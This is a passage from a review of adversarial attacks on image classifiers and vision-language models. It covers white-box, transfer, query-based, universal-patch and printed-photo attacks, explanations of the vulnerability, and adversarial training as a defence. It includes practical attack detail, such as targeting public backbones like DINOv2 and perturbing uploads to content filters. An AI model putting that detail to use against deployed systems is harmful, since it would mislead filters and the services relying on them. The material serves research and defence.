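Hesse and colleagues ran AutoAttack on 326 classifiers, including many recent designs. Nearly every model that had not been trained against attacks fell below 10% accuracy.

Hesse and colleagues do not state AutoAttack's budget alongside their results. *A Comprehensive Study on Robustness of Image Classification Models* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2023) tested some of the same adversarially trained models, and the two sets of figures agree if Hesse and colleagues used a budget of 4/255 and reported the share of each model's clean accuracy that survived the attack. If so, 11 ordinary models kept an average of 4% of their clean accuracy, which means their average accuracy fell from 82% to about 3%. Versions of the same designs trained on adversarial images kept 68% of their clean accuracy.

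Weaker attacks can make models seem much more robust than they are. Hesse and colleagues' main measure combines FGSM with a ten-step PGD attack, both at 8/255. By this measure, 19 models with standard training kept 12% of their clean accuracy, and a longer, more elaborate training recipe raised the figure to 47%. Under AutoAttack, which is stronger, the same two groups kept 3% and 5%, so the recipe gave almost no protection against it.

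Recent general-purpose networks are also vulnerable. In *Dithering Defense*, Belousov, Pulfer and colleagues (2026) attacked a small version of DINOv2, a network that learned from images without labels. Developers can attach small task-specific parts to such a network without retraining it. On Pascal VOC, a photograph collection with far fewer classes than ImageNet, PGD with 50 steps and a budget of only 3/255 reduced the network's accuracy from 94.89% to 0.00%. Other uses of the network also failed, such as finding pictures of the same landmark, where average precision fell from 84.46% to 0.46%.

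Tests on ImageNet also show that self-supervised models are vulnerable to attack, though the DINOv2 result itself is not an ImageNet score. Hesse and colleagues examined 13 self-supervised models, including several versions of DINOv2, with only a final classification layer trained on labels. Under AutoAttack, these models kept an average of 6% of their clean accuracy.

### Whether accuracy or size helps

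Su and colleagues found that more accurate networks were easier to attack. For 18 networks from 2012 to 2017, they measured the average size of the smallest change that caused an error. This size fell roughly in line with the logarithm of the network's ordinary error rate, so each halving of the error rate came with a drop of about the same amount. A network's design mattered more than its size, although deeper versions of the same design were slightly harder to attack under the ℓ∞ norm.

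Hesse and colleagues found instead that models with higher accuracy on clean images tended to be more robust to their two simple attacks. The rank correlation between clean accuracy and robustness was 0.44, where 1 means the two measures put the models in the same order and 0 means the orders are unrelated. The correlation between model size and robustness was 0.18.

Su and colleagues looked for the smallest change that fooled each model, while Hesse and colleagues limited the size of the change and counted the images still classified correctly. Hesse and colleagues also included newer training recipes, some of which raise scores under simple attacks. They report that their statistically significant conclusions also hold under AutoAttack, a stronger test, but the differences between models are small there and a higher rank offers little protection. Excluding the highest and lowest tenth of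 models, the average robustness score under AutoAttack was 4%, with a standard deviation of 3 points.

Liu and colleagues' benchmark, ARES, shows that two models can rank differently at different budgets. For each of 1,000 photographs, they searched for the smallest budget at which an attack succeeded, then plotted accuracy against the budget. As the budget grew, some models with high clean accuracy, including a Swin transformer at 83.4%, lost accuracy faster than models with lower clean accuracy. Ordinary vision transformers best withstood attacks with large budgets, although a mid-sized one had a clean accuracy of only 75.8%. Liu and colleagues say this dependence on the budget explains why researchers had disagreed over whether transformers resist attacks better than convolutional networks.

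More training data did not consistently help either. Pretraining on a larger version of ImageNet made vision transformers harder to attack but Swin transformers easier. Among models without adversarial training, neither accuracy nor size reliably predicts robustness, so it has to be measured directly.

### Attacks without the weights

In a transfer attack, the attacker makes adversarial images on a substitute model, called the surrogate, and uses them against the target. Su and colleagues tested all 306 combinations of surrogate and target among their 18 networks. Adversarial images made on networks from the VGG family transferred well to all the others. Most images made on other networks worked only against networks in the same family as the surrogate.

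ARES found a similar pattern in newer models. ConvNeXt, a recent convolutional design, was the best surrogate. Attacks transferred less well between convolutional networks and transformers than within either group, so an attacker generally does better with a surrogate from the same group as the target. Su and colleagues suggest that an attacker could also use the pattern to help identify a hidden network, by checking which family's adversarial images fool it.

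Several techniques make transfer more likely. One requires the wrong class to win by a margin κ instead of just barely. For a target class t, the attacker minimises

max(highest other score − z_t, −κ)

together with the size of the change. A larger κ usually improves transfer, but it requires a bigger perturbation and makes the attack fail more often on the surrogate itself. Another technique averages the gradient over several shifted, resized or noisy copies of the image, so that the result depends less on the surrogate's exact response to one arrangement of pixels.

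Query-based attacks send trial images to the target classifier. Estimating a full gradient by changing one colour value at a time would take more than 150,000 queries for a single step. Square Attack avoids this by changing random square regions and keeping the changes that bring the classifier closer to an error. Within AutoAttack, it can use up to 5,000 queries per image. If the classifier returns only its top class, the attacker can start from a picture it already gets wrong and gradually move that picture towards the original, checking that the answer stays wrong.

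An attacker who relies on transfer does not need to test images on the target, but cannot be sure that the images will fool it. Querying the target gives the attacker direct feedback, although a service can charge for queries, limit them or notice thousands of nearly identical pictures.

### One change for many images

The attacks so far calculate a new perturbation for every photograph. A universal perturbation is a single pattern that an attacker can add to many photographs. To find one, the attacker looks for the δ that maximises the average loss:

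max E[ L(f(x + δ), y) ], with every |δᵢ| ≤ ε

The average covers a collection of images, all changed by the same perturbation δ. Computing δ can be slow, but applying it takes only one addition per photograph. Because δ is not tailored to any one picture, it generally has to be larger to work than a perturbation made for a single picture.

An attacker can also apply the same idea to a small region, using a visible patch with pixels of any colour and leaving the rest of the picture unchanged. To make the patch work in many scenes, the attacker adjusts it on varied photographs until the classifier tends to output the chosen class. A small ℓ∞ limit would exclude such large pixel changes, so robustness to tiny perturbations does not guarantee robustness to patches.

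Sen and Mayer's book gives success rates for three patch sizes. The table shows how often ResNet-34's top prediction was the patch's class. On a 224-by-224-pixel image, the smallest patch covers 2% of the area and the largest 8%.

| Class of the patch | 32 × 32 pixels | 48 × 48 pixels | 64 × 64 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rooster | 78.75% | 92.01% | 97.82% |
| Balloon | 81.17% | 92.35% | 97.44% |
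| Electric guitar | 54.47% | 87.08% | 95.93% |
| Radio | 22.35% | 75.49% | 94.03% |
| Computer keyboard | 0.04% | 68.46% | 92.97% |

These rates are high for a targeted attack that works across many pictures, but not every patch succeeded. On GoogLeNet, the largest balloon patch worked on 98.76% of images, while the largest rooster patch worked on only 0.94%. A failure like this may mean that the search got stuck before finding a good patch, so it is weak evidence that the network resists patches of that class.

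### Printed and photographed images

Photographing an image blurs it, adds noise and changes its colours, which could erase a fine perturbation. Kurakin and colleagues tested this by printing original and adversarial images on an office printer and photographing the pages with a phone. They used normal indoor lighting and pointed the camera roughly straight at the page, without controlling the angle or distance precisely. Software then cropped each picture from the photo and fed it to Inception v3. The table shows top-1 accuracy with a budget of 16, four times the usual one.

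| Attack | Originals, photographed | Adversarial, digital file | Adversarial, photographed |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 79.8% | 36.3% | 36.4% |
| Iterative | 72.9% | 28.4% | 49.0% |
| Iterative, least likely class | 71.1% | 1.0% | 60.0% |

The attack that was most effective on digital images was the least effective after printing, which disrupted its precise adjustments more than FGSM's coarser noise. Each experiment used 102 randomly chosen images, so the percentages have standard errors of up to about 5 points, much less than the size of the reversal. At the usual budget of 4, FGSM reduced accuracy on photographed images from 72.5% to 52.9%.

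An attacker can also choose which pictures to print. Kurakin and colleagues repeated the test using only images whose digital versions had fooled the network with at least 80% confidence. With FGSM at a budget of 16, the network got only 5.1% of the photographed versions right. But selecting images this way made the iterative attacks less effective. For the basic version, the network got 60.0% of the selected photographs right, compared with 49.0% when the images were chosen at random. The high confidence probably depended on fine details that the camera destroyed.

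In separate tests on 1,000 images, changes in brightness and contrast restored the right answer for less than 5% of the FGSM and basic iterative images that had fooled the network. Blur, noise and JPEG compression could restore it for 80% to 90% of the images made by iterative attacks, but none of these changes undid every attack.

Kurakin and colleagues did not account for the camera when they calculated the perturbations for the printed tests. An attacker who included simulated blur, noise and camera angles in the calculation could expect to fool the classifier more often, so the researchers treat their success rates as a lower limit.

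### Vision-language models

Vision-language models, which connect images with text, are no more robust to adversarial images than ordinary classifiers. Hesse and colleagues tested 24 vision-language models, including versions of CLIP, without fine-tuning them on ImageNet's labels. They compared these with ordinary classifiers built on the same or similar image networks. Under AutoAttack, the vision-language models kept an average of 1% of their clean accuracy, and the ordinary classifiers kept 9%.

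Attacks also affect models that write answers. Belousov and colleagues tested PaliGemma, a Google model in which an image encoder passes its output to a language model. They targeted the encoder's output rather than the answer, changing the photograph by at most 3/255 so that the output pointed as far as possible from its direction for the original. They used PGD and a stronger method called SIA, which averages gradients over randomly transformed copies of the image.

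| Task | Unaltered | PGD | SIA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes-or-no questions | 95.94% | 82.44% | 70.97% |
| Questions with a number as the answer | 72.69% | 50.29% | 32.44% |
| Other questions | 77.12% | 51.79% | 32.70% |

The drop on yes-or-no questions looks modest partly because guessing would get many of them right. SIA more than halved accuracy on the other questions. An attack aimed at a particular wrong answer might lower accuracy further, since SIA used neither the question nor the language model.

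### Which attacks are practical

White-box access is realistic because many applications use networks whose weights are public. An attacker who suspects that a service uses DINOv2 can download the model and use it to calculate perturbations. The PaliGemma tests show that the attacker does not need the rest of the system. Belousov and colleagues warn that one perturbation that misleads a shared network can affect every application built on that network.

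The attacker must also be able to get the image to the classifier intact. This is easiest when the system accepts uploaded files, as some content filters do. Even then, the service may resize or compress the image, which can weaken a finely tuned perturbation. When the classifier gets its images from a camera, a patch or a coarse printed pattern is more practical, though people can easily see a patch.

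There is much less public evidence of adversarial images being used in real attacks than of their use in laboratories. Kurakin and colleagues used printed images to fool a phone app whose network differed from the one they had attacked, and repeated the demonstration at a hacking contest in 2016. Other researchers have demonstrated that stickers on stop signs can mislead sign-recognition systems. The real attackers behind the fraudulent web pages in NIST's case study used only simple edits.

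It is hard to tell whether known cases are scarce because attacks are rare or because they go unnoticed. A successful adversarial image looks like an ordinary photograph, and the resulting mistake looks like an ordinary error, so victims may not recognise an attack. But attackers have little reason to calculate a perturbation when simple cropping or blurring works.

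## Why small changes are enough, and what test error has to do with it

An attacker can make a good classifier fail by shifting each colour value in an image by at most 4/255, while random noise of the same size has almost no effect. Such small shifts are enough mainly because an image has so many colour values that their tiny effects can add up. Researchers still disagree about why networks are so sensitive to these combined effects, and whether a more accurate classifier has to be more fragile.

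### Many small changes in one direction

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, argued that even a very simple classifier is vulnerable if its input is large enough. Take one whose score for a class is a weighted sum of the n colour values:

z = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

The weights are the gradient of this score, so with a signed step of size ε, as in FGSM, every change pushes the score up. With m as the average size of the weights, ignoring their signs, the score rises by

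ε(|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|) = εmn

Random noise can also change every value by ε, but the direction of each change is random, so most of the effects cancel. If all the weights are the same size, the typical change in the score (its standard deviation) is εm√n. The attacker's change to the score is therefore √n times as large, or about 388 times for 150,528 values.

Suppose, for illustration, that each weight has a size of 0.001. With a budget of 4/255, the attacker can move the score by 2.36, while random noise typically moves it by 0.006. In the earlier example, "desk" led "computer keyboard" by half a point, so the attacker's change could easily reverse their order. Real weights vary in size, which somewhat reduces the ratio between the attacker's change and the typical change from noise. If the weights follow a normal distribution, the ratio is about 310.

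Goodfellow and colleagues demonstrated this on a linear classifier that distinguished handwritten 3s from 7s with an error of 1.6%. One signed step with ε = 0.25 raised its error to 99%. This ε is much larger than the usual one for ImageNet, but each digit image has only 784 pixel values and is almost purely black and white, so people can still read the digits.

Deep networks are nonlinear, but designers build them largely from nearly linear parts, which are easier to train. When Goodfellow and colleagues changed an image of a digit along the direction given by the sign of the gradient, the network's scores changed in nearly straight lines, and it gave wrong answers over a long stretch of the path. An attacker therefore needs the right direction more than an exact location, which helps explain why one perturbation can work on many photographs.

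It may also explain why attacks transfer between models, since models trained on the same task tend to learn similar weights. When a neural network and a linear classifier both misclassified an adversarial digit, they assigned it the same wrong class 84.6% of the time.

*A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016) called the linear explanation "currently generally accepted". *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) challenged it. Many networks consist of linear pieces joined together, and the paper counts the pieces between an image and its adversarial version. It finds many, and more than in a random direction, which it treats as a refutation. However, the number of pieces does not measure how sharply the scores bend where the pieces join.

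The attacks also suggest that networks are only partly linear. If a two-class score were exactly linear, no attack could do better than a single signed step, yet many small steps cause far more errors in real networks. The formula also does not explain the size of the weights. If a classifier spread the same evidence over four times as many pixels, its weights could be a quarter as large, and εmn would stay the same.

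### From errors in noise to the nearest error

In *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) started from a more ordinary weakness, classifiers' mistakes on noisy photographs. They used Gaussian noise, which changes each colour value by an independent random amount drawn from a normal distribution.

The pictures that a classifier gets wrong make up its error set. Suppose that the boundary of this set is flat and that everything beyond it is an error. Such a region is called a half-space, and its distance from a correctly classified photograph is

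d = −σΦ⁻¹(μ)

- d is the straight-line (ℓ2) distance from the photograph to the nearest error.
- σ is the standard deviation of the noise in each colour value.
- μ is the share of noisy copies of the photograph that the classifier gets wrong.
- Φ(t) is the probability that a normal variable with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 is below t. Φ⁻¹ is the inverse, so Φ⁻¹(0.01) is −2.33, because such a variable is below −2.33 about 1% of the time.

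Only the part of the noise that points straight at the boundary can move a noisy copy across it. That part is a normal variable with standard deviation σ, however many colour values the image has. A copy becomes an error when this part exceeds d, so μ = Φ(−d/σ), which rearranges to the formula above.

The total length of the noise, by contrast, grows with the number of colour values, n, and is about σ√n. With σ = 0.1, a typical noisy copy of an ImageNet-sized image is 38.8 away from the original. If the classifier gets 1% of these copies wrong, the nearest error is 0.23 away, about 167 times closer. With only three colour values, the noise would be about 0.17 long, so the nearest error would be farther away than a typical noisy copy.

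Reducing the number of errors in noise moves the nearest one surprisingly little:

| Share of noisy copies wrong (σ = 0.1) | Distance to the nearest error |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.13 |
| 1% | 0.23 |
| 0.01% | 0.37 |
| One in a billion | 0.60 |

The usual attack can also easily cover a distance of 0.23. If the colour values all matter equally, the attacker can do this by changing about 23,000 of the 150,528 values by 1/255 each.

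To test the formula, Ford and colleagues found the noise level at which a network misclassified 1% of a photograph's noisy copies, then used PGD to search for the nearest error. They tested networks for CIFAR-10 and two versions of Inception v3 for ImageNet, one of them trained on noisy images. Most distances were close to the formula's prediction. An adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network deviated most, with errors farther away than predicted. The team had no robust ImageNet network to test.

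The formula can still be badly wrong for a single photograph. An ImageNet network classified 0.1% of the noisy copies of a panda picture as "miniature poodle" at σ = 0.08, from which the formula predicts an error at a distance of 0.246. A targeted attack found one at 0.189. An attack that accepted any wrong answer found "indri", a kind of lemur, at 0.024, about a tenth of the predicted distance.

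A theorem called the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality removes the assumption of a flat boundary. Let E be any error set, and let μ be the share of noisy copies that fall in it, with μ below one half. If d* is the median distance from a noisy copy to the nearest point in E, then

d* ≤ −σΦ⁻¹(μ)

The two sides are equal when E is a half-space. So for a given error rate in noise, no shape keeps errors farther from the typical noisy copy than a flat boundary does. With σ = 0.1, this median distance could reach 1.0 only if the classifier got fewer than one noisy copy in 10²³ wrong.

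Ford and colleagues found that their five networks were already close to this limit. To move errors much farther from noisy images, the networks would have to make fewer mistakes on those images. This is hard. A CIFAR-10 network trained with noise of σ = 0.15 classified 99.9% of noisy training images correctly, but only 77.5% of noisy test images.

Training on noise improved resistance to small attacks, but less than adversarial training did. It also raised the ImageNet network's average accuracy on artificially damaged photographs from 45.0% to 52.6%, but reduced its accuracy on photographs with added fog from 60.0% to 54.0%. The connection between adversarial images and ordinary damage is therefore strongest for noise.

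### Two spheres

Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, proved a similar result for a task without added noise. Each example is a point on one of two spheres with the same centre and radii of 1 and 1.3, and the classifier has to tell which sphere the point is on. If a classifier gets a share μ of the inner sphere wrong, the average distance from a point on that sphere to the nearest error is at most about

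Φ⁻¹(1 − μ) / √n

where n is the number of dimensions. The bound holds for every classifier, however it works. Its cause is that nearly all the surface of a high-dimensional sphere lies close to the equator, whichever point one chooses as the pole. Even a cap around the pole with only 1% of the surface extends almost to the equator, so it comes close to most points on the sphere.

In an experiment with 500 dimensions, Gilmer and colleagues trained a network on 50 million points. It then classified 20 million new points without a mistake. An attack that could move points only along the sphere still found errors on the inner sphere, at an average distance of 0.18 from the starting points. By comparison, the closest two of 10,000 random points were 1.25 apart. For an error rate of one in 10 million, the bound would allow an average distance of up to about 0.23.

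A simpler network shows how such rare errors can be so close to correctly classified points. It had 500 coefficients, and each had to be within a certain range for the network to classify every point correctly. After training on a million points, it also made no mistakes on 20 million random ones, even though most of its coefficients were outside the range. The effects of these wrong coefficients cancelled out on random points, but an attacker can look for a point where they add up, much as in the linear account.

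### Ordinary errors and adversarial errors

These theorems do not show that a 9% error on clean ImageNet photographs makes adversarial images inevitable. The isoperimetric inequality applies to noisy images, and the sphere theorem to an artificial task. A similar theorem for photographs would require a mathematical description of how photographs are distributed, which nobody has. The 9% also includes photographs with faulty labels, which the classifier may have classified correctly.

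Real classifiers can also be much less robust than their error rate would allow. For handwritten digits, Gilmer and colleagues constructed a hypothetical error set that contained 1% of the images, and the average distance from an image to that set was 6.59. For an ordinary network with an error of 0.7%, the average distance was only 1.3. Robustness on digits can therefore improve without a reduction in ordinary error, and adversarial training has achieved this. Ford and colleagues found that adversarial training had made one digit classifier robust to small changes but no better at handling noise.

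In *When adversarial examples are excusable*, Kindermans and Staats (2022) examined whether ordinary and adversarial errors occur on the same kinds of image. They generated small pictures of curves and trained a network on 66 million of them to tell whether a curve crosses itself. Because a program drew each curve from a list of numbers, they could change the numbers gradually and recalculate the correct answer. This let them estimate how far each picture was from the true boundary between the classes.

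The network was 98.75% accurate on new pictures. Of its mistakes, 53% were very close to the true boundary, compared with 6% of all pictures, and many were hard for people too. An attack that changed the pixels by at most 0.15 in ℓ2 norm reduced accuracy to 12.86%. These adversarial errors occurred almost everywhere, including on curves that obviously crossed themselves.

When Kindermans and Staats let the attacker change only the shape of the curve, accuracy never fell below 94.8%. They conclude that pixel attacks work mainly by producing pictures unlike any the drawing program could make. Training on noisy pictures partly addressed this problem and kept accuracy at 92.84% under the same pixel attack. Most of the remaining errors were near the true boundary.

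On this task, eliminating the ordinary mistakes would have left most of the adversarial ones. ImageNet may be similar, since most of the best classifiers' real mistakes involve classes that look alike. But Kindermans and Staats had about 55 times as many training images as ImageNet, all with exact labels, and noise training was much less effective when Ford and colleagues tested it on photographs.

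### Predictive but fragile features

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) proposes that many adversarial changes carry information about the class, whereas the explanations so far treat them as meaningless. Ordinary training rewards any pattern that predicts the label, including faint ones that people cannot see, and an attacker can reverse a faint pattern with a small change to the image.

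They define a feature as any function f that turns an image into a number. For two classes with labels y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is

useful if E[ y · f(x) ] > 0

robustly useful if E[ min y · f(x + δ) ] > 0, with the minimum over all permitted perturbations δ

A useful feature that fails the second test is non-robust. Suppose two independent features distinguish cats from dogs. The first averages +1 for cats and −1 for dogs, with a standard deviation of 1. The second averages +0.01 for cats and −0.01 for dogs, with a standard deviation of 0.005. An attacker can shift each feature by up to 0.02.

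| Features used | Accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| First only | 84.1% | 83.6% |
| Second only | 97.7% | 2.3% |
| Both, weighted for the highest ordinary accuracy | 98.7% | 8.8% |

A network trained only for accuracy would rely heavily on the second feature because its values overlap so little between the classes.

To test whether such features exist in real images, Ilyas and colleagues trained a classifier on images with apparently wrong labels:

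1. They took a training image, such as a dog, and chose another class, such as "cat".
2. They changed the image slightly until an ordinary classifier answered "cat". A person would still see a dog.
3. They labelled the changed image "cat" and added it to a new training set.
4. They trained a new classifier on this set and tested it on unaltered images with their normal labels.

In one version they chose the new class at random. In the other, they gave every image of a given class the same wrong label, so the visible features consistently pointed to that label. The table gives accuracy on unaltered test images, including images from a simplified ImageNet with a few broad classes.

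| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Simplified ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Changed images, random new class | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Changed images, fixed new class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Random guessing on CIFAR-10 would be right 10% of the time. A classifier that learned only what a person can see in the second version would do even worse, because it would label every real dog a cat. The perturbations must therefore contain patterns that also occur in real pictures of the new class.

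Another explanation of transfer is that different networks can learn the same patterns. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on the version with fixed new classes. Adversarial images from the original network most often fooled the designs that had learned most from this version.

One objection is that the perturbations could also contain weak traces of robust features. Goh showed that this happens in the random version in *Robust Feature Leakage* (2019). Ilyas and colleagues replied that such leakage could not explain the results of the fixed version, where the robust features favour the wrong class.

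A second objection is that some adversarial images contain no useful pattern. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, constructed images that fooled one network but did not transfer to others or teach a new classifier anything useful. Ilyas and colleagues accept that such cases exist and claim only that fragile features are one cause. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls images that exploit blind spots in one network's weights "adversarial bugs" and argues for treating them separately.

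*Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions how useful the fragile features are. It argues that if they were as informative as ordinary features, networks should be able to learn good general representations of images from them alone. A feature could pass Ilyas and colleagues' test by helping to predict labels and still fail this broader test.

In *Reducing Information Dependency Does Not Cause Training Data Privacy*, Torp, Smith and Breuer (2026) deliberately trained face-recognition networks to use fragile features, to stop attackers from reconstructing the training faces. The share of reconstructions that another network could identify fell from 84% to 6.5%, but their networks became easier to fool with adversarial images.

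### Features that share directions

Other explanations concern how a network stores features. Each layer turns an image into a list of numbers, which we can treat as a point in a space with one dimension per number. Many researchers think features correspond to directions in this space. If a layer stores more features than it has dimensions, their directions can't all be perpendicular, so some overlap, which is called superposition. For example, ResNet-18 calculates 1,000 class scores from only 512 numbers.

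If feature i has strength aᵢ and a direction vᵢ of length 1, then measuring feature j gives

aⱼ + Σ aᵢ (vᵢ · vⱼ), summed over all the other features i

The product vᵢ · vⱼ is zero for perpendicular directions and grows as they align. An ordinary image activates few features, so the sum stays small. An attacker can activate many features slightly, choosing them so that their effects on feature j all have the same sign. These small effects add up as in the linear account, with overlapping features in place of colour values.

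*Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2025) tested this in small artificial networks where the researchers could control how much features overlapped. When the networks had a dimension for every class, 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial examples. With fewer dimensions, PGD found perturbations that closely matched the ones calculated from the overlaps. Attacks transferred between networks 98% of the time when the training data forced the networks into nearly the same arrangement of features, and 5% of the time when it did not.

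Stevinson and colleagues then trained vision transformers on small photographs and checked whether an attack changed the scores of uninvolved classes as the overlaps predicted. The correlation was 0.89 when the networks had two dimensions to represent the ten CIFAR-10 classes, but only 0.16 when they had ten. Overlap therefore explains the form of attacks well in highly compressed networks, but much less well in networks with more dimensions. They conclude that overlap is enough to make a network vulnerable but is not the only possible cause.

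*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (Gorton and Lewis, 2025) suggests that superposition may be the main cause. Gorton and Lewis compared ImageNet-trained ResNet-18 models that differed in robustness. To estimate superposition, they used sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks that try to break a layer's activity down into a few features at a time. The autoencoders reconstructed the activity of the more robust models more accurately, which suggests less superposition. PGD also increased the average number of active features in the last stage from 126 to 351.

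This evidence is indirect. Gorton and Lewis could change the overlap and measure its effect on robustness only in toy models, because nobody has a way to do this in a real network. A review, *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), also notes that the evidence from trained networks depends on indirect measures.

### Whether accuracy and robustness conflict

Some of these explanations imply that greater accuracy makes a classifier more fragile, and others imply the opposite. Su and colleagues provide the best-known evidence of a conflict on ImageNet. They fitted a curve to six of their 18 networks, those with the best combinations of accuracy and robustness. For a targeted attack with a random target class, the average size of the smallest successful change was about

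ℓ∞ size = 0.062 + 0.029 × ln(top-1 error)

with the error written as a fraction. This gives 0.038 for AlexNet, with an error of 43.1%, and 0.011 for NASNet, a 2017 network with an error of 17.3%. Each halving of the error reduces the size by about 0.02.

A more accurate network gets more of the difficult photographs right, and these might be easier to attack. Su and colleagues therefore repeated the test on 327 photographs that all 18 networks had classified correctly, and found the same trend. They suggest that a network able to distinguish dog breeds has to respond to finer details, which gives an attacker more to exploit.

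However, the curve cannot hold for today's best classifiers, because it reaches zero at an error of about 11.8% and would give a negative size at 9%. It is also based on only six networks, which differ in design as well as accuracy. Hesse and colleagues found a moderate correlation in the opposite direction among 326 newer models under simple attacks (see the previous section).

The theory of fragile features explains how accuracy and robustness could conflict. In the example of cats and dogs, a classifier must largely give up the second feature to resist the attack, so its ordinary accuracy falls from 98.7% to about 84%. Adversarial training also usually lowers accuracy on ImageNet, by amounts given in the next section. But Ilyas and colleagues also describe a task on which adversarial training finds a classifier that is both perfectly accurate and perfectly robust, while ordinary training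 finds one that is accurate but fragile.

Superposition, in which a network's features overlap, would create a different conflict between robustness and accuracy. Gorton and Lewis argue that if this overlap is the main cause of vulnerability, a network of a given size can become robust only by storing fewer features, which would make it less accurate. A larger network might recover the lost accuracy.

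On the spheres, a classifier can become much more robust only by making fewer errors, yet adversarial training can reduce accuracy on clean photographs. Ford and colleagues see no contradiction, because the same training can improve accuracy on noisy photographs, and their bound concerns the noisy ones. They add that limits based on clean error may also exist, but that current classifiers may be too far from those limits for them to matter.

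People can recognise objects in photographs despite changes of 4/255, so accurate recognition does not in principle require this fragility. The amount of training data may partly explain the difference. Gilmer and colleagues' simpler network learned to separate the spheres perfectly and had no adversarial examples when it was trained on an unlimited supply of new points, but it did have them when training was limited to a million points.

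## Defences: training on attacks, cleaning the input and proving robustness

Training a network on attacked images has held up best as a defence. The strongest ImageNet classifier trained this way keeps 71% accuracy under attacks that leave ordinary classifiers with almost none. On unaltered photographs, it is about seven percentage points less accurate than the best ordinary classifiers. Many other defences looked effective until someone designed an attack specifically for them. Mathematical proofs of robustness rule out such attacks, but only for much smaller changes to the image.

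Early research on defences aimed to improve both security and ordinary accuracy. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) warned in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* that transfer attacks could threaten real systems. Earlier work on small datasets had also found that training on adversarial images reduced errors on clean ones. Researchers had tested such defences only on small images, such as handwritten digits and CIFAR-10, and Kurakin and colleagues wanted to apply them to ImageNet.

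### Adversarial training as a min-max problem

Ordinary training looks for weights θ that make the average loss small. Adversarial training looks for weights that make the average worst-case loss small:

min over θ of E[ max L(f_θ(x′), y) ], with the maximum over all x′ within distance ε of x

The maximum is the attacker's problem and the minimum is the trainer's. In practice, each training step works as follows:

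1. Take a batch of training images with their labels.
2. Attack each image using the network's current weights, for example with three steps of PGD within 4/255.
3. Calculate the loss on the attacked images, keeping the original labels.
4. Adjust the weights to reduce that loss, then go on to the next batch.

The attack has to start afresh for every batch, because a network with new weights has new weaknesses.

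Nobody can find the exact worst-case loss for a large network. An attack gives only a lower bound on it, as Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026) point out in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*. A network can therefore do well against the attack used in training and still fail against a stronger one.

The attack also greatly increases the computation needed for training. Ordinary training needs one backpropagation per image, and an attack with K steps adds K more. Training with ten steps takes about 11 times as much computation, and training with three takes about four times as much. Researchers therefore use weaker attacks on ImageNet than on small datasets. *Generalist++* (2025), for instance, used three PGD steps on ImageNet instead of ten.

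### The first attempt on ImageNet

Kurakin and colleagues trained Inception v3 on batches of 32 images and replaced half of each batch with adversarial versions. Each adversarial image had 0.3 times the weight of a clean one, so adversarial images contributed about 23% of the total weight in the loss. To save computation, they made each adversarial image with a single step toward the class the network considered least likely. A network trained with one fixed ε resisted only that ε, so they chose a random ε of up to 16 (on the 0 to 255 pixel scale) for each image. Training ran on 50 machines for about 150,000 steps, or almost 190 passes through ImageNet's training set.

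The table shows accuracy on the validation images, with a budget of 4 for the attacks.

| Test images | Top-1, ordinary training | Top-1, adversarial training | Top-5, ordinary training | Top-5, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 78.4% | 77.6% | 94.0% | 93.8% |
| One step toward the least likely class | 27.2% | 74.0% | 55.6% | 91.9% |
| Many steps toward the least likely class | 5.5% | 7.5% | 18.8% | 21.3% |
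| Many steps away from the right class | 28.1% | 25.2% | 34.8% | 33.6% |

The network learned to resist the one-step attack almost completely and lost less than one percentage point of accuracy on clean images. Against attacks with many steps, it was hardly better than an ordinary network, and sometimes worse.

Kurakin and colleagues also noticed that networks trained and tested with FGSM could be more accurate on adversarial images than on clean ones. FGSM uses the correct label to calculate how to change an image, and its single step produces a simple, predictable pattern. The networks had learned to infer the label from this pattern, an effect the researchers called label leaking. They recommended testing with one-step attacks that do not use the true label.

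They also tried training on many-step attacks, but gained nothing from it. They suggested that resisting so many kinds of change might require much larger networks.

### From 29% to 71% robust accuracy

Later researchers did make many-step training work. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) set up *RobustBench*, a public ranking for which they rerun the tests themselves instead of relying on each paper's own figures. For ImageNet, they use AutoAttack with a budget of 4/255 on 5,000 photographs. The table follows the most robust models in their ranking, with an ordinary network for comparison.

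| Year | Network | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| – | ResNet-50, ordinary training | 76.52% | 0.00% |
| 2019 | ResNet-50 | 62.56% | 29.22% |
| 2020 | WideResNet-50-2 | 68.46% | 38.14% |
| 2022 | XCiT-L12 | 73.76% | 47.60% |
| Feb 2023 | Swin-L, from Liu and colleagues | 78.92% | 59.56% |
| Dec 2023 | Swin-L, with a training method called MIMIR | 78.62% | 59.68% |

Part of the rise comes from newer network designs. Liu and colleagues found that adversarial training worked much better on transformers than on convolutional networks, and best on Swin transformers. They also found that adversarially trained networks severely overfit their training images. Most of the training techniques that helped, such as varying the images and averaging the weights over time, work by limiting this overfitting.

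A stronger training attack can also help. *A Light Recipe to Train Robust Vision Transformers* (2022) reports that the largest XCiT network, trained on one-step attacks, did worse than a medium-sized one under the first part of AutoAttack. Training with two-step attacks fixed this and gave the 47.60% in the table.

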